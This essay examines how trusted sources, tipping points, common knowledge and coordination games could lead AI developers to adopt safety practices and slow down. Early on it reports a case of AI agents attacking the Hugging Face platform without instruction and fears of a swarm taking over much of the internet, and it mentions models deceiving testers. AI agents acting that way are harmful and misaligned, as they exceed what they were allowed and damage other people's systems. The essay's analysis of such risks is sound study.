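# How trusted sources of information can move AI developers to take safety risks seriously

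## What it would mean for AI developers to take safety risks seriously

An AI developer is a person or company that builds artificial intelligence models, and a frontier developer builds the most capable ones. For more than a decade, some researchers have warned that such models carry catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm, through accident or misuse. Much of the technical response is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A safety technique only helps if the people who train the models use it, so there is a separate question of how developers as a group might come to treat the dangers as a normal part of their work. One proposed answer relies on trusted sources, which are people, organizations or documents that an audience believes on questions it cannot check for itself.

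In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, warned of loss of control over AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He pointed to a recent case in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

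Several groups decide how AI is built. Researchers and engineers choose methods and run tests. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from 80,000 Hours, estimates that only a few thousand people have the know-how to pursue superintelligent AI. Executives set budgets and release dates. Investors matter because training a frontier model is expensive (Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*), and their influence has grown. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, says he felt fairly well insulated from the commercial side but thinks that would be harder now. Governments can overrule all of these people, though in September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026).

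Most outsiders cannot judge the warnings for themselves. 80,000 Hours observes that they look to smart people they trust to learn which views are sensible. Many insiders cannot judge the warnings much better. An engineer who designs chips has no special knowledge of whether a model would deceive its testers, the strongest models are often unreleased and held by a rival company, and the worst dangers would come from systems nobody has built yet.

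### Four levels of change

"Taking risks seriously" can mean anything from a private worry to a cancelled product, so it helps to separate four levels. The first is *belief*, as when an engineer at an imaginary company, Larch, reads an outside evaluator's report and comes to think that Larch's next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The second is a *public statement*, as when Larch's chief executive tells a newspaper that such models need strict limits. The third is *routine practice*, where Larch tests every model for biological misuse before release and new staff learn the test in their first week without anyone having to argue for it. The fourth is *costly restraint*, where a model fails the test and Larch holds it back for six months while a competitor signs up Larch's customers.

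A change at one level may not reach the next. People can keep their beliefs private. When the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with lab employees about extinction risk, most of those who spoke had already left their companies. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026) attributes this to cultural pressure on current staff and, in some cases, a lack of permission to speak. A belief can also be widespread and change little. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) points out that it had been public knowledge for years that many AI researchers thought AI could kill humanity.

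AI developers can endorse a slowdown more easily than they can carry one out. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both agreed in public. Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026).

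AI companies' routine safety work falls short of what the industry already knows how to do. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites ratings of this work by the organisation SaferAI. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that copied every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference.

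Developers can also adopt safer practices without believing the risks are serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Amodei reports that once a few had done so, the other companies almost always took more interest in that practice. A manager who dismisses the danger might still adopt a safety test to stop losing staff. However, Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and has an obvious interest in the story.

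### Ruthenis's plan for the industry

In May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, *Reshaping the AI Industry* (Ruthenis, 2022) gave an early full statement of the strategy on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Ruthenis first asked whether every developer would use a solution to alignment if someone found one tomorrow but it raised the computing needed for training by 10%. If nobody can persuade developers to go to a little trouble for safety now, Ruthenis asked, what would change later? Ruthenis also argued from a rough estimate that there are 49 units of other AI research for every unit of safety research. At that ratio, the hours spent on alignment would double if every researcher gave it 2% more of their time.

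Ruthenis's essay sorts the possible approaches by audience. Ruthenis expected direct appeals to insiders to be difficult, because most researchers had already heard the warnings and dismissed them. The essay instead favors targeting a few leading researchers and the heads of companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, whose views should spread to the rest of the field.

Indirect appeals offer insiders something else they want, such as better pay, a less crowded field or more interesting problems. Ruthenis thought campaigners could be open about why they were making these offers, and expected the offers to attract newcomers more than established stars. A related tactic is to find safety topics that suit the industry's preference for measurable progress, separable problems and profit. The favoured topic was mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

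Plan B was to appeal to outsiders, through measures such as new laws, public pressure and limits on the supply of chips. Ruthenis feared that lobbying would produce badly aimed bans full of loopholes, and that any success would make developers less willing to listen.

The last approach is to change research culture. The essay draws on an idea from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher. Someone who has only seen bridges made of piled-up wood may see nothing to worry about in a bigger pile, but after watching one proper structural analysis, they will notice when it is missing. Similarly, if it became normal for developers to partly understand their own models, their ignorance of the rest might start to look alarming.

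How to argue depends on what the listener knows. Ruthenis defines persuasion as changing a person's set of beliefs, and framing as changing how much weight the person gives to beliefs they already hold. Persuasion works best on people new to the subject, especially on the first attempt, because a failed attempt leaves them better informed and harder to persuade. Framing works better the more the listener knows. An AI researcher who has heard of the risk but ranks it low therefore needs a new way of seeing it, and repeating the basic case will not help. This claim comes from a paper on changing public opinion, so applying it to AI specialists is a guess.

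In the essay, Ruthenis looked for a fact that meets three conditions. It must be true, the field must be able to fit it easily into its shared picture of reality, and incentives must shift towards safety once everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. The claim that powerful unaligned AI will end the world fails because the field will not accept it. Ruthenis found no fact that met all three conditions and suspected that the whole idea was too clever to work. The Hugging Face attack may be the closest candidate since. It is real and public, and Amodei urged every frontier company to behave as though it had happened to them.

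Ruthenis also set a rule against deception. Under this rule, planners should drop any plan that would fail and discredit them if the plan and the reasoning behind it became common knowledge. The rule is a practical constraint as much as a moral one because the strategy depends on trust.

In *Reshaping the AI Industry*, Ruthenis predicts that progress will be difficult all the way, because carefulness tends to erode as organisations decay and people's values drift. Threshold models of group behaviour do allow for a point after which most people follow without further pushing, and Ruthenis grants that the first 10% of progress might make the rest easier.

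Its boldest claim was that getting the industry to take AI risk seriously is both necessary and sufficient for survival. A commenter writing as johnswentworth argued that it is neither. Persuading the industry would only delay the danger, because the technical problem would remain unsolved and, as computing got cheaper, someone in a basement would eventually build an unsafe system anyway. Nor was persuasion necessary, since any group able to solve alignment would probably also be ahead in building powerful AI. Ruthenis replied that "sufficient" meant sufficient for the existing safety community, which could then leave the work to the industry, and that progress on alignment brings progress on capabilities, but not necessarily the reverse.

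The reply withdraws most of the claim to sufficiency. Ruthenis has the stronger argument on necessity, and it is stronger now than in 2022 because a small outside group can hardly lead the field when the work requires tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines.

Other comments addressed why researchers who believe the risks are real might not work on them. Koen Holtman thought that many researchers might agree that long-term risks need more work, but that most would not change careers over it, and that trying to frighten them into agreeing and changing careers at once was a losing strategy. An anonymous commenter said that a worried student might stay away from safety research because doctoral students need publishable results within about a year, and the field offered few such projects.

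In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Ruthenis (2025) now argued that campaigners should turn from researchers to the general public. Ruthenis held that nearly all researchers who cared about the question had made up their minds, and that more alarming papers and demonstrations had almost no value. Ruthenis still mentioned reframing the issue for insiders, but reluctantly and as a risky option. One commenter disagreed, saying that machine learning researchers revise their views on these questions all the time, and that better evidence would come as real systems grew closer to the dangerous ones.

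Ruthenis offered no data, and at least one prominent insider has since changed position. Amodei, who thought in 2023 that a slowdown made little sense, called for one in 2026. But he already believed in the risks, and he attributes the change to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack rather than to anyone's argument.

### Persuading insiders or pressing from outside

The debate has three positions. The first is to persuade insiders through sources they respect. Its supporters point out that a few people make the important decisions, and that those people respond to colleagues and evidence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits this "inside game" with winning significant computing power for alignment research at frontier labs and helping to shape government policy. The policy gains proved fragile. Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order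 on AI, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act.

The second position is to bypass insiders and work through voters and the law. The CeSIA essay argues that companies already know what to do but competition stops them from doing it, so governments have to enforce it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar case from outside the safety movement, arguing that technology follows money and that regulation changes what is profitable. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has tried this approach. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the group briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 backed its campaign on binding regulation and extinction risk. This backing consists of public statements by politicians, which are still several steps away from making a developer show restraint. Trusted sources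 matter here too. The head of CeSIA admits to often ignoring a problem until a second, independent source raises it, and assumes that policymakers do much the same.

A third group distrusts the warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, and think the forecasts overrate present technology and underrate the complexity of the world. Some critics suspect that the warnings are marketing or an attempt to win rules that favour one company. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy complains instead that funding for the rival camps has polarised policymakers while AI's effects on civil rights need attention. If these critics are right, persuading developers to act on the warnings would impose burdens for little benefit. However,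 their doubt about *imminent* danger is compatible with a smaller or later risk, which many researchers believe exists.

In 2025 and 2026 several safety groups moved towards the second position. Donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to get elite institutions to take the risk seriously. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was funding online content about AI safety, with 30 projects by April 2026, and the eight-week Frame Fellowship was training video makers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long done technical and philosophical work on AI risk, turned to public outreach, and its president, Nate Soares, toured with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety announced its support for a campaign by video creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers, who asked viewers to sign a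 call for a global slowdown.

Such efforts reach people. ControlAI's own videos drew about 8,000 views in all over 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But watching a video doesn't mean being persuaded by it, and turnout has been modest. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). The same article includes an argument against a mass movement from the commentator Anton Leicht, who fears that a campaign trying to address everyone's worries about AI will end up dropping extinction risk and will waste the expert credibility that is the field's best asset.

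In the autumn of 2026, the importance of AI to American voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Even then it ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, according to figures reproduced in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The trigger appears to have been an insider, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. But the outside campaign had also contributed, since Representative Greg Casar had already come to believe in the danger by reading Soares's book.

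## Theories of tipping points in groups

Ruthenis allowed that early progress in changing the AI industry might make the rest easier. Social scientists have studied that possibility since the 1970s, mostly to understand riots, revolutions and the spread of new products. They look for a tipping point, the share of a group that must act in a new way before most of the rest follow without further pushing. Their models can explain how a group might tip and what would stop it. Whether AI developers are near such a point depends on facts about them that no general model contains.

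### Granovetter's threshold model

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, considers choices between two options, such as joining a strike or staying at work, where the costs and benefits depend on how many others have joined. Each person acts once the number or share of others acting reaches that person's threshold, the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for them. A tenured teacher risks less by striking than an untenured one, and so will tend to have a lower threshold.

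The standard example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0, another of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window without waiting for anybody. The person at 1 sees one rioter and joins in. The person at 2 then sees two rioters and joins in, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first rioter still breaks a window. But nobody joins in, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

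The two crowds have almost the same average threshold, 49.5 and 49.51, but a newspaper would describe the first as a radical mob and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Granovetter's example shows that what a group does reveals little about what its members want. An AI company where nobody refuses risky work may employ many people who would refuse if two or three colleagues went first. Likewise, a wave of refusals wouldn't prove that most of the staff had become more worried.

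The method works for any mix of thresholds. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% of people are acting now, the share acting in the next round is F(60%), because those are the people for whom 60% is enough. The process stops at a share r where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the curve is narrow, hardly anyone has a very low threshold, so the action stalls. As the curve widens, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2, although the average threshold is still 25.

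Whether many people act can also depend on chance. Granovetter imagined drawing random crowds of 100 from a city where people's thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. In just over half of these crowds, nobody riots or only one person does, because the draw happened to miss the people needed to start the chain. Friendship can matter as much as luck. Someone with a threshold of 50% would not normally join a crowd where 48 of 100 people are rioting. But if 15 of their 20 friends in the crowd have joined, and each friend counts double, the crowd feels like 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so they join.

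Granovetter took people's preferences as given. He also chose his numbers for clarity, so a forecast for a real group would need that group's actual thresholds. A trusted source could change the result by lowering thresholds, if it convinced people that the danger is greater or that speaking up is safer than they thought. It could also correct their beliefs about how many others already agree.

### Hidden opinions and common knowledge

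In the simplest version of Granovetter's model, everyone can see what everyone else is doing, but opinions are easier to hide than actions such as rioting. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used preference falsification, or stating a view one does not hold because of social pressure, to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In a study from September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position to be very secure. As late as the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was telling close associates that the Shah would survive.

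In Kuran's model, each person chooses whether to support the government or the opposition in public. Supporting the more popular side brings social rewards, while misrepresenting one's own opinion is uncomfortable. One person's support has almost no effect on who rules, so people ignore that effect when they choose. As a result, private discontent can grow for years without any visible effect. In one of Kuran's cases, a fifth of the population fully favours the opposition, but nobody supports it publicly.

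A change in expectations can lead people to voice opposition they had kept hidden. In another of Kuran's cases, once people expect that more than 20% support the opposition, the most discontented declare their support. This encourages the slightly less discontented to join them, and so on until support is unanimous. Kuran suggests that exposing how many people have been hiding their views could start this process.

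But Kuran also describes a society in which no revelation about other people's opinions could start a revolution, because people are less discontented and gain less from dissent. Even if everyone there expected 70% to support the opposition, only 20% would do so. Expectations would then fall, and support would fall back to zero.

Kuran's account also gives a reason to distrust unanimity after a group has tipped. As the Shah weakened, many of his supporters went over to Khomeini. Similarly, an executive who praises AI safety once every rival does may be no more sincere than one who kept quiet about it earlier.

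Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group wrongly believe that most others disagree with them. It can arise when many people hide the same view. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, credits the concept to the social psychologist Floyd Allport and uses it more broadly, for any systematic misjudgement of what one's peers think, feel or privately do. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites research in which most Americans preferred that the United States act together with other countries, but many of them thought the majority wanted it to act alone. Such mistakes may also affect behaviour at work. *I Want to but I Won't* linked pluralistic ignorance in Japan to weaker intentions to take paternity leave.

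People can overestimate as well as underestimate how many others share a belief, so campaigners should not assume that hidden agreement exists. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* compared real and perceived opinion in 11 countries. In seven of them, people underestimated how many of their compatriots believed that climate change was mainly human-caused, by about 12 percentage points in Brazil. In the other four they overestimated it, by about 17 points in China. Publishing the true figure in China would make the belief look less common than people think. A campaign to reveal the private worries of AI researchers could backfire in the same way, so campaigners would need to measure those worries first.

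People may need more than accurate private knowledge to act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says aloud that the instructor will be late, this becomes common knowledge, meaning that they all know it, they all know that they all know it, and so on without end.

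The same entry describes a puzzle in which announcing a fact everyone already knows changes what people do. Two diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and says that a bell will ring repeatedly until the messy people have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy faces and would have wiped at the first ring. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Neither could have reasoned this way before the announcement, because neither knew that the other knew someone was messy.

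This matters most when people want to act only if others do. The political scientist Michael Chwe (2015), in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?*, imagines millions of people who would each join a march if a million others did. Everyone staying home and everyone marching are both stable outcomes. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* identifies the possibility of several stable outcomes as the main finding of the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on such models at about the same time as Granovetter. To switch from one outcome to the other, people have to expect each other to switch.

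As evidence, Chwe describes a study by Eric Arias in a Mexican village, where people heard a radio-style drama against violence towards women. The drama had an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, but no significant effect when they listened alone at home. The study covered only one village and measured attitudes, so it gives modest support to such a broad theory.

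Chwe's other example is footbinding in China, which had lasted for more than 1,000 years but ended within a generation. Members of reform societies publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge made the new norm common knowledge. It also gave daughters with unbound feet men they could marry, which made it easier for families to change in a way that an announcement alone would not have.

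At Larch, the imaginary AI company, every engineer might read an alarming evaluation alone and assume that colleagues had dismissed it. If the evaluator presented it at a staff meeting, each engineer would know that the others had heard it. They would also need to know that the others believed it, which is easier when the source is widely known for accuracy than when only people who are already worried trust it.

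### Contagion and influential people

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call something a simple contagion if contact with one source is enough to pass it on, as with a cold or news of a football score. A complex contagion needs contact with at least two sources. Costly, risky or controversial behaviour often spreads this way.

Simple and complex contagions differ in the number of sources they need, not the number of exposures. If each meeting with an infected person carries a 10% chance of infection, seven meetings with the same person carry a 52% chance. But a complex contagion that needs two sources will not spread to someone who meets one enthusiast seven times.

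Centola and Macy offer four reasons why people might need several sources. Some actions are only worthwhile once others have joined. A surprising claim is more believable when different people confirm it. Doctors, for instance, hesitated to use new treatments until they saw colleagues using them. Approval from several friends makes an unusual act seem legitimate, and excitement builds when people gather.

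The pattern of friendships that spreads news fastest can be a bad one for spreading costly behaviour. A rumour can pass between two companies through a single friendship between engineers, but a habit of refusing to release untested models might need many overlapping friendships to spread, so that an engineer at the second company hears from several people who already refuse. Repeating one report through many channels may not help much if the audience knows it all comes from the same source. Two evaluators who reach the same result independently should be more persuasive.

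Ruthenis's plan relied partly on winning over a few leading researchers whose views would then spread. Such people are opinion leaders, members of a profession whose judgement colleagues seek and follow. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, used computer simulations to test how much opinion leaders matter. They simulated populations of 10,000 people, each of whom could influence a random set of others. In the main case, a person adopted a new behaviour once about 18% of the people who influenced them had done so. Watts and Dodds then made one person adopt it and counted how many followed. They called the 10% who could directly influence the most people "influentials".

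How far a behaviour spread depended far more on the density of connections than on who adopted it first. In a sparse network, the behaviour soon ran out of people to reach. In a dense one, each person was watching so many others that a single adopter had no effect. Large cascades occurred only between these extremes, where almost anyone could start one. Influentials started larger cascades than other people, but the difference was usually smaller than their extra contacts would suggest. In a network where the average person influenced three others and an influential about six, influentials' cascades were barely larger than average. The cascades depended on a connected mass of easily influenced people, who would each adopt after seeing just one contact do so.

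Watts and Dodds then changed the assumptions in favour of influentials. In one version, the best-connected person influenced 119 others, about 40 times the average. Under borderline conditions, influentials in that version started cascades more than ten times as large as average. But when the simulated people belonged to tight groups, influentials sometimes started smaller cascades than ordinary people did, because they mixed mainly with other influentials, who were hard to sway.

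These results come from simulations, and Watts and Dodds called their conclusions tentative. They also left out media figures and the heads of organisations. Their doubts therefore apply to a respected researcher who persuades colleagues one at a time, and much less to a chief executive who can order every team to run a safety test. Ruthenis wanted to reach both kinds of people, but those who can give orders seem more promising. Watts and Dodds may even have overestimated how easily behaviour that requires personal sacrifice spreads, because their cascades needed people who would follow a single example. If people need several examples before they refuse risky work, a campaign might do better to recruit five people on one team than one person at each of five companies.

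### How norms emerge, spread and become habits

A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group should do, backed by approval or disapproval. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) describe three stages in the life of a successful international norm: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

New norms start with people who promote them, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross, which persuaded governments to treat wounded soldiers and medical staff as neutral. He had to convince commanders who were used to treating captured medics and supplies as spoils of war. Promoters also need an organisation to work through, and its staff may shape or block the norm. Economists at the World Bank resisted norms about fighting poverty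 because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

In the cascade, states adopt the norm because other states have. Their leaders want to seem legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach 20 states, roughly a third of those at the time, and all of them had faced strong pressure at home. Over the next 20 years about 48 more followed, some with no domestic pressure. The ban on land mines had the support of 60 states by May 1997, again about a third, and 124 had joined the treaty by December.

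The one-third figure is a rough pattern drawn from norms that succeeded. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never tip and that scholars had no theory of why or when tipping happens. In one laboratory setting, a committed minority (people who keep to a new behaviour whatever the others do) of about 25% was enough to tip the group.

Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to the ban, whereas Britain and France, which produced them, may have helped to set off the cascade. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join, and a land mine treaty still protects people in the countries that obey it. In a slowdown of AI development, the critical members would be the frontier developers, and support from hundreds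 of small software firms would matter little. If even one frontier developer carried on, most of the danger might remain.

In the last stage, public statements of a norm turn into routine practice, and people follow the norm without thinking about it. Few people now debate, for example, whether women should vote. Professional training helps bring this about because it teaches values along with technique, as when medical schools teach doctors to put life first. Repetition helps too, and a change in procedure can slowly alter what people think is right.

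### A game between two companies

Persuasion and social approval may not be enough to move a developer that would lose a lot by acting alone. In an invented example, Larch and its only rival, Alder, each choose whether to race ahead with a new AI model or slow down for safety work. If only one company races, it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If both race or both slow down, each gains 50. Each company loses 1,000 if there is a catastrophe.

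Suppose first that both companies put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% if neither races, 0.8% if one does and 1% if both do. If both slow down, each has an expected payoff of 50 minus 0.1% of 1,000, which is 49. The same calculation gives the other payoffs. In the higher-risk case, both companies believe each probability is ten times as large, at 1%, 8% and 10%.

| Larch | Alder | Larch's expected payoff, lower risk | Larch's expected payoff, higher risk |
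|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 49 | 40 |
| Races | Slows | 92 | 20 |
| Slows | Races | −8 | −80 |
| Races | Races | 40 | −50 |

At the lower risk, Larch does better by racing whatever Alder does. Racing gets it 92 instead of 49 if Alder slows, and 40 instead of −8 if Alder races. Alder faces the same figures, so both race and get 40 each, although each would get 49 if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the competitive pressure on real AI companies.

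People can fail to cooperate even when they have common knowledge of their situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help at harvest. The farmer with the later crop correctly expects no help in return once the first harvest is in, and so offers none. Both lose part of their crop.

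At the higher risk, each company's best choice depends on what its rival does. If Alder slows, Larch gets 40 by slowing and only 20 by racing. If Alder races, Larch gets −50 by racing and −80 by slowing. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both companies slow and one where both race. The dilemma has become a problem of mutual assurance, in which each company is willing to slow if it can count on the other to slow too.

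If a trusted evaluator convinced both companies that the higher figures were right, their own interests would favour a joint slowdown, without any new law or change in what they value. But with these payoffs, their probability estimates would have to rise a little more than sevenfold before slowing became the better reply to a rival that slows. If the estimates only doubled, both companies would still race. At more than 25 times the original figures, slowing would be the better choice even against a rival that raced, though only because one company's restraint noticeably lowers the risk when there are only two companies.

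Between those points, each company still needs assurance that the other will slow down. In the higher-risk game, Larch should slow only if it thinks Alder is more than 60% likely to do the same. Larch may accept the evaluator's report but suspect that Alder rejects it. It would then expect Alder to race, and would race too. If Alder has the same suspicion about Larch, both companies will race even though both believe they should slow down. A public report that each company knows the other trusts would remove that suspicion. Larch would also want outside inspections to show what Alder is doing, or a contract with penalties.

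### When there is no tipping point

In the lower-risk game, each company would race however many others slowed, because racing always has the higher payoff. Raising companies' estimates of the risk may not help if they bear little of the harm they cause. Suppose Larch accepts the higher probabilities but expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, 100 instead of 1,000. Its payoffs are then the same as in the lower-risk game, so it races. Better evidence about the danger could not change that choice, though liability or regulation could.

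A group may also fail to tip because newcomers replace those who stop. If investors respond to Larch's slowdown by funding a new company that races, the number of racers stays the same and Alder has no reason to reconsider. The high cost of frontier models limits such entry, but existing rivals can also take Larch's place. Axios reports American fears that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Replacement can block change inside a company too. The most worried employees are likely to have low thresholds for refusing risky work, but they may also be the first to resign. If Larch hires less worried people in their place, it repeats Granovetter's swap of a person with a threshold of 1 for a person with a threshold of 2, and colleagues who would have refused after seeing others do so keep working.

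Finally, people can respond only to conduct they can see. Alder might really slow down, but if Larch can't check, Alder's restraint won't count toward Larch's threshold. Public statements are easy to make and observe, so they can spread through a group without much else changing. Published safety tests are also visible but take more work. A decision to hold back an unreleased model is the hardest for a rival to verify, so a tipping point is least likely to appear for costly restraint without outside help.

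## Experiments on group conventions and trusted sources

In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs, decide who acts first and repeat the same situation with new people, which nobody can do with the AI industry. Researchers have used experiments to find out how large a committed minority must be to change a group's convention, and whether people act differently once they learn what their peers or a body of experts think.

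### A committed minority in a naming game

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round, a computer paired the players at random, and each player typed a name for the face. Partners gained 10 cents if their answers matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own partners' answers and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

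Then a few players who were secretly working for the researchers began typing the same new name in every round, whatever their partners did. In five groups, these confederates made up less than 25% of the players, and by the final round only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the other players switched. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failing and getting most of the other players to switch.

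A model in the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) explains where the 25% comes from. In the model, each player uses the name that came up most often in their recent rounds. With a memory of about 12 rounds, it correctly predicted about 80% of the real players' choices. If 20% of a group always type the new name, an ordinary player will have met two or three of them in the last 12 rounds. The chance that the new name is ahead is then about 1% (counting ties as half), so almost nobody switches. If 25% always type the new name, the chance is about 3%. The few who switch make the new name more common, which raises the chance for everyone else to about 5%, then 7%, and so on until the whole group has changed. In large simulated groups, the threshold was 24.2%.

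The dividing line depends on the game. If players remembered 100 rounds, the committed minority would need to be about 40% of the group. If the new name paid twice as much as the old one, players would switch after meeting it in just over a third of their recent rounds, and a minority of less than 10% would be enough. If the old name paid twice as much, the minority would need to be slightly more than 40%, by the calculation above. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to hold everywhere.

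The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, and once everyone had switched they were no worse off than before. Some choices in AI development are similar. For example, companies might not care which format they use to report test results, as long as customers can compare them, so a stubborn minority could decide which one they all use. A safety test that delays every release is different because it remains a burden to a company even after all its rivals have adopted it. The confederates also had nothing to lose, whereas real campaigners inside a company would personally suffer for each failed attempt, and some would give up.

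### Groups that stay stuck

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups in which anyone who wanted change had to risk their own money. In a laboratory, they divided 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, a player met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm. Players' preferences then changed one by one, until everyone would earn more from green.

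Two partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour. The first person to try green therefore paid the most. Let b be the extra money a player gets from their preferred colour, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of the group choosing green. If the penalty rises in proportion to the share choosing the other colour, a player who chooses blue has a chance q of meeting a green player and paying p × q, so their expected loss is p × q². A player who chooses green expects to lose p × (1 − q)². A player who prefers green does better by choosing it once b exceeds the difference between these losses, which happens when q passes 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p. This tipping point is 43% if b is 14% of p, and it falls if the benefit is larger or the penalty is smaller.

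Andreoni and colleagues ran nine versions of the game, with six groups in each.

| Version of the game | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of players' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| News of preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
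| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for those who moved first | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the basic version, every group kept a norm that all its members had come to dislike. Pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others privately prefer, cannot explain this, because the instructions told players how fast preferences would change. Players kept to the norm because each would have lost money by switching early. Those who could set the penalty raised it over time, especially after paying a large one themselves, although a low penalty might have let them abandon the norm together.

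Five of the six groups that held a poll went on to change, even though the poll did not alter anyone's payoff. It took place in period 14, when a clear majority probably wanted green, and it gave players a reason to expect that others would now move. Faster feedback seems to have had the opposite effect. Players made fewer attempts to start a change, probably because they could see at once that nobody was following. Offering a prize produced more early movers in every group, but only half the groups changed, since a prize for leaders gives no incentive to the slightly more cautious people who have to move next. With six groups in each version, the difference between three successes and five could easily be due to chance, but the difference between none and six is much harder to attribute to chance.

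Most of the people who started a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. They tended to dislike conformity and to be more willing to take risks.

An AI company could easily run a similar poll, but it would help only if most of the staff wanted change, as all the students eventually did.

### What Saudi men believed about their neighbours

Real groups often lack the accurate information that Andreoni's students had. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh for sessions of about 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But about three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room had agreed, even though the average participant knew half of the others.

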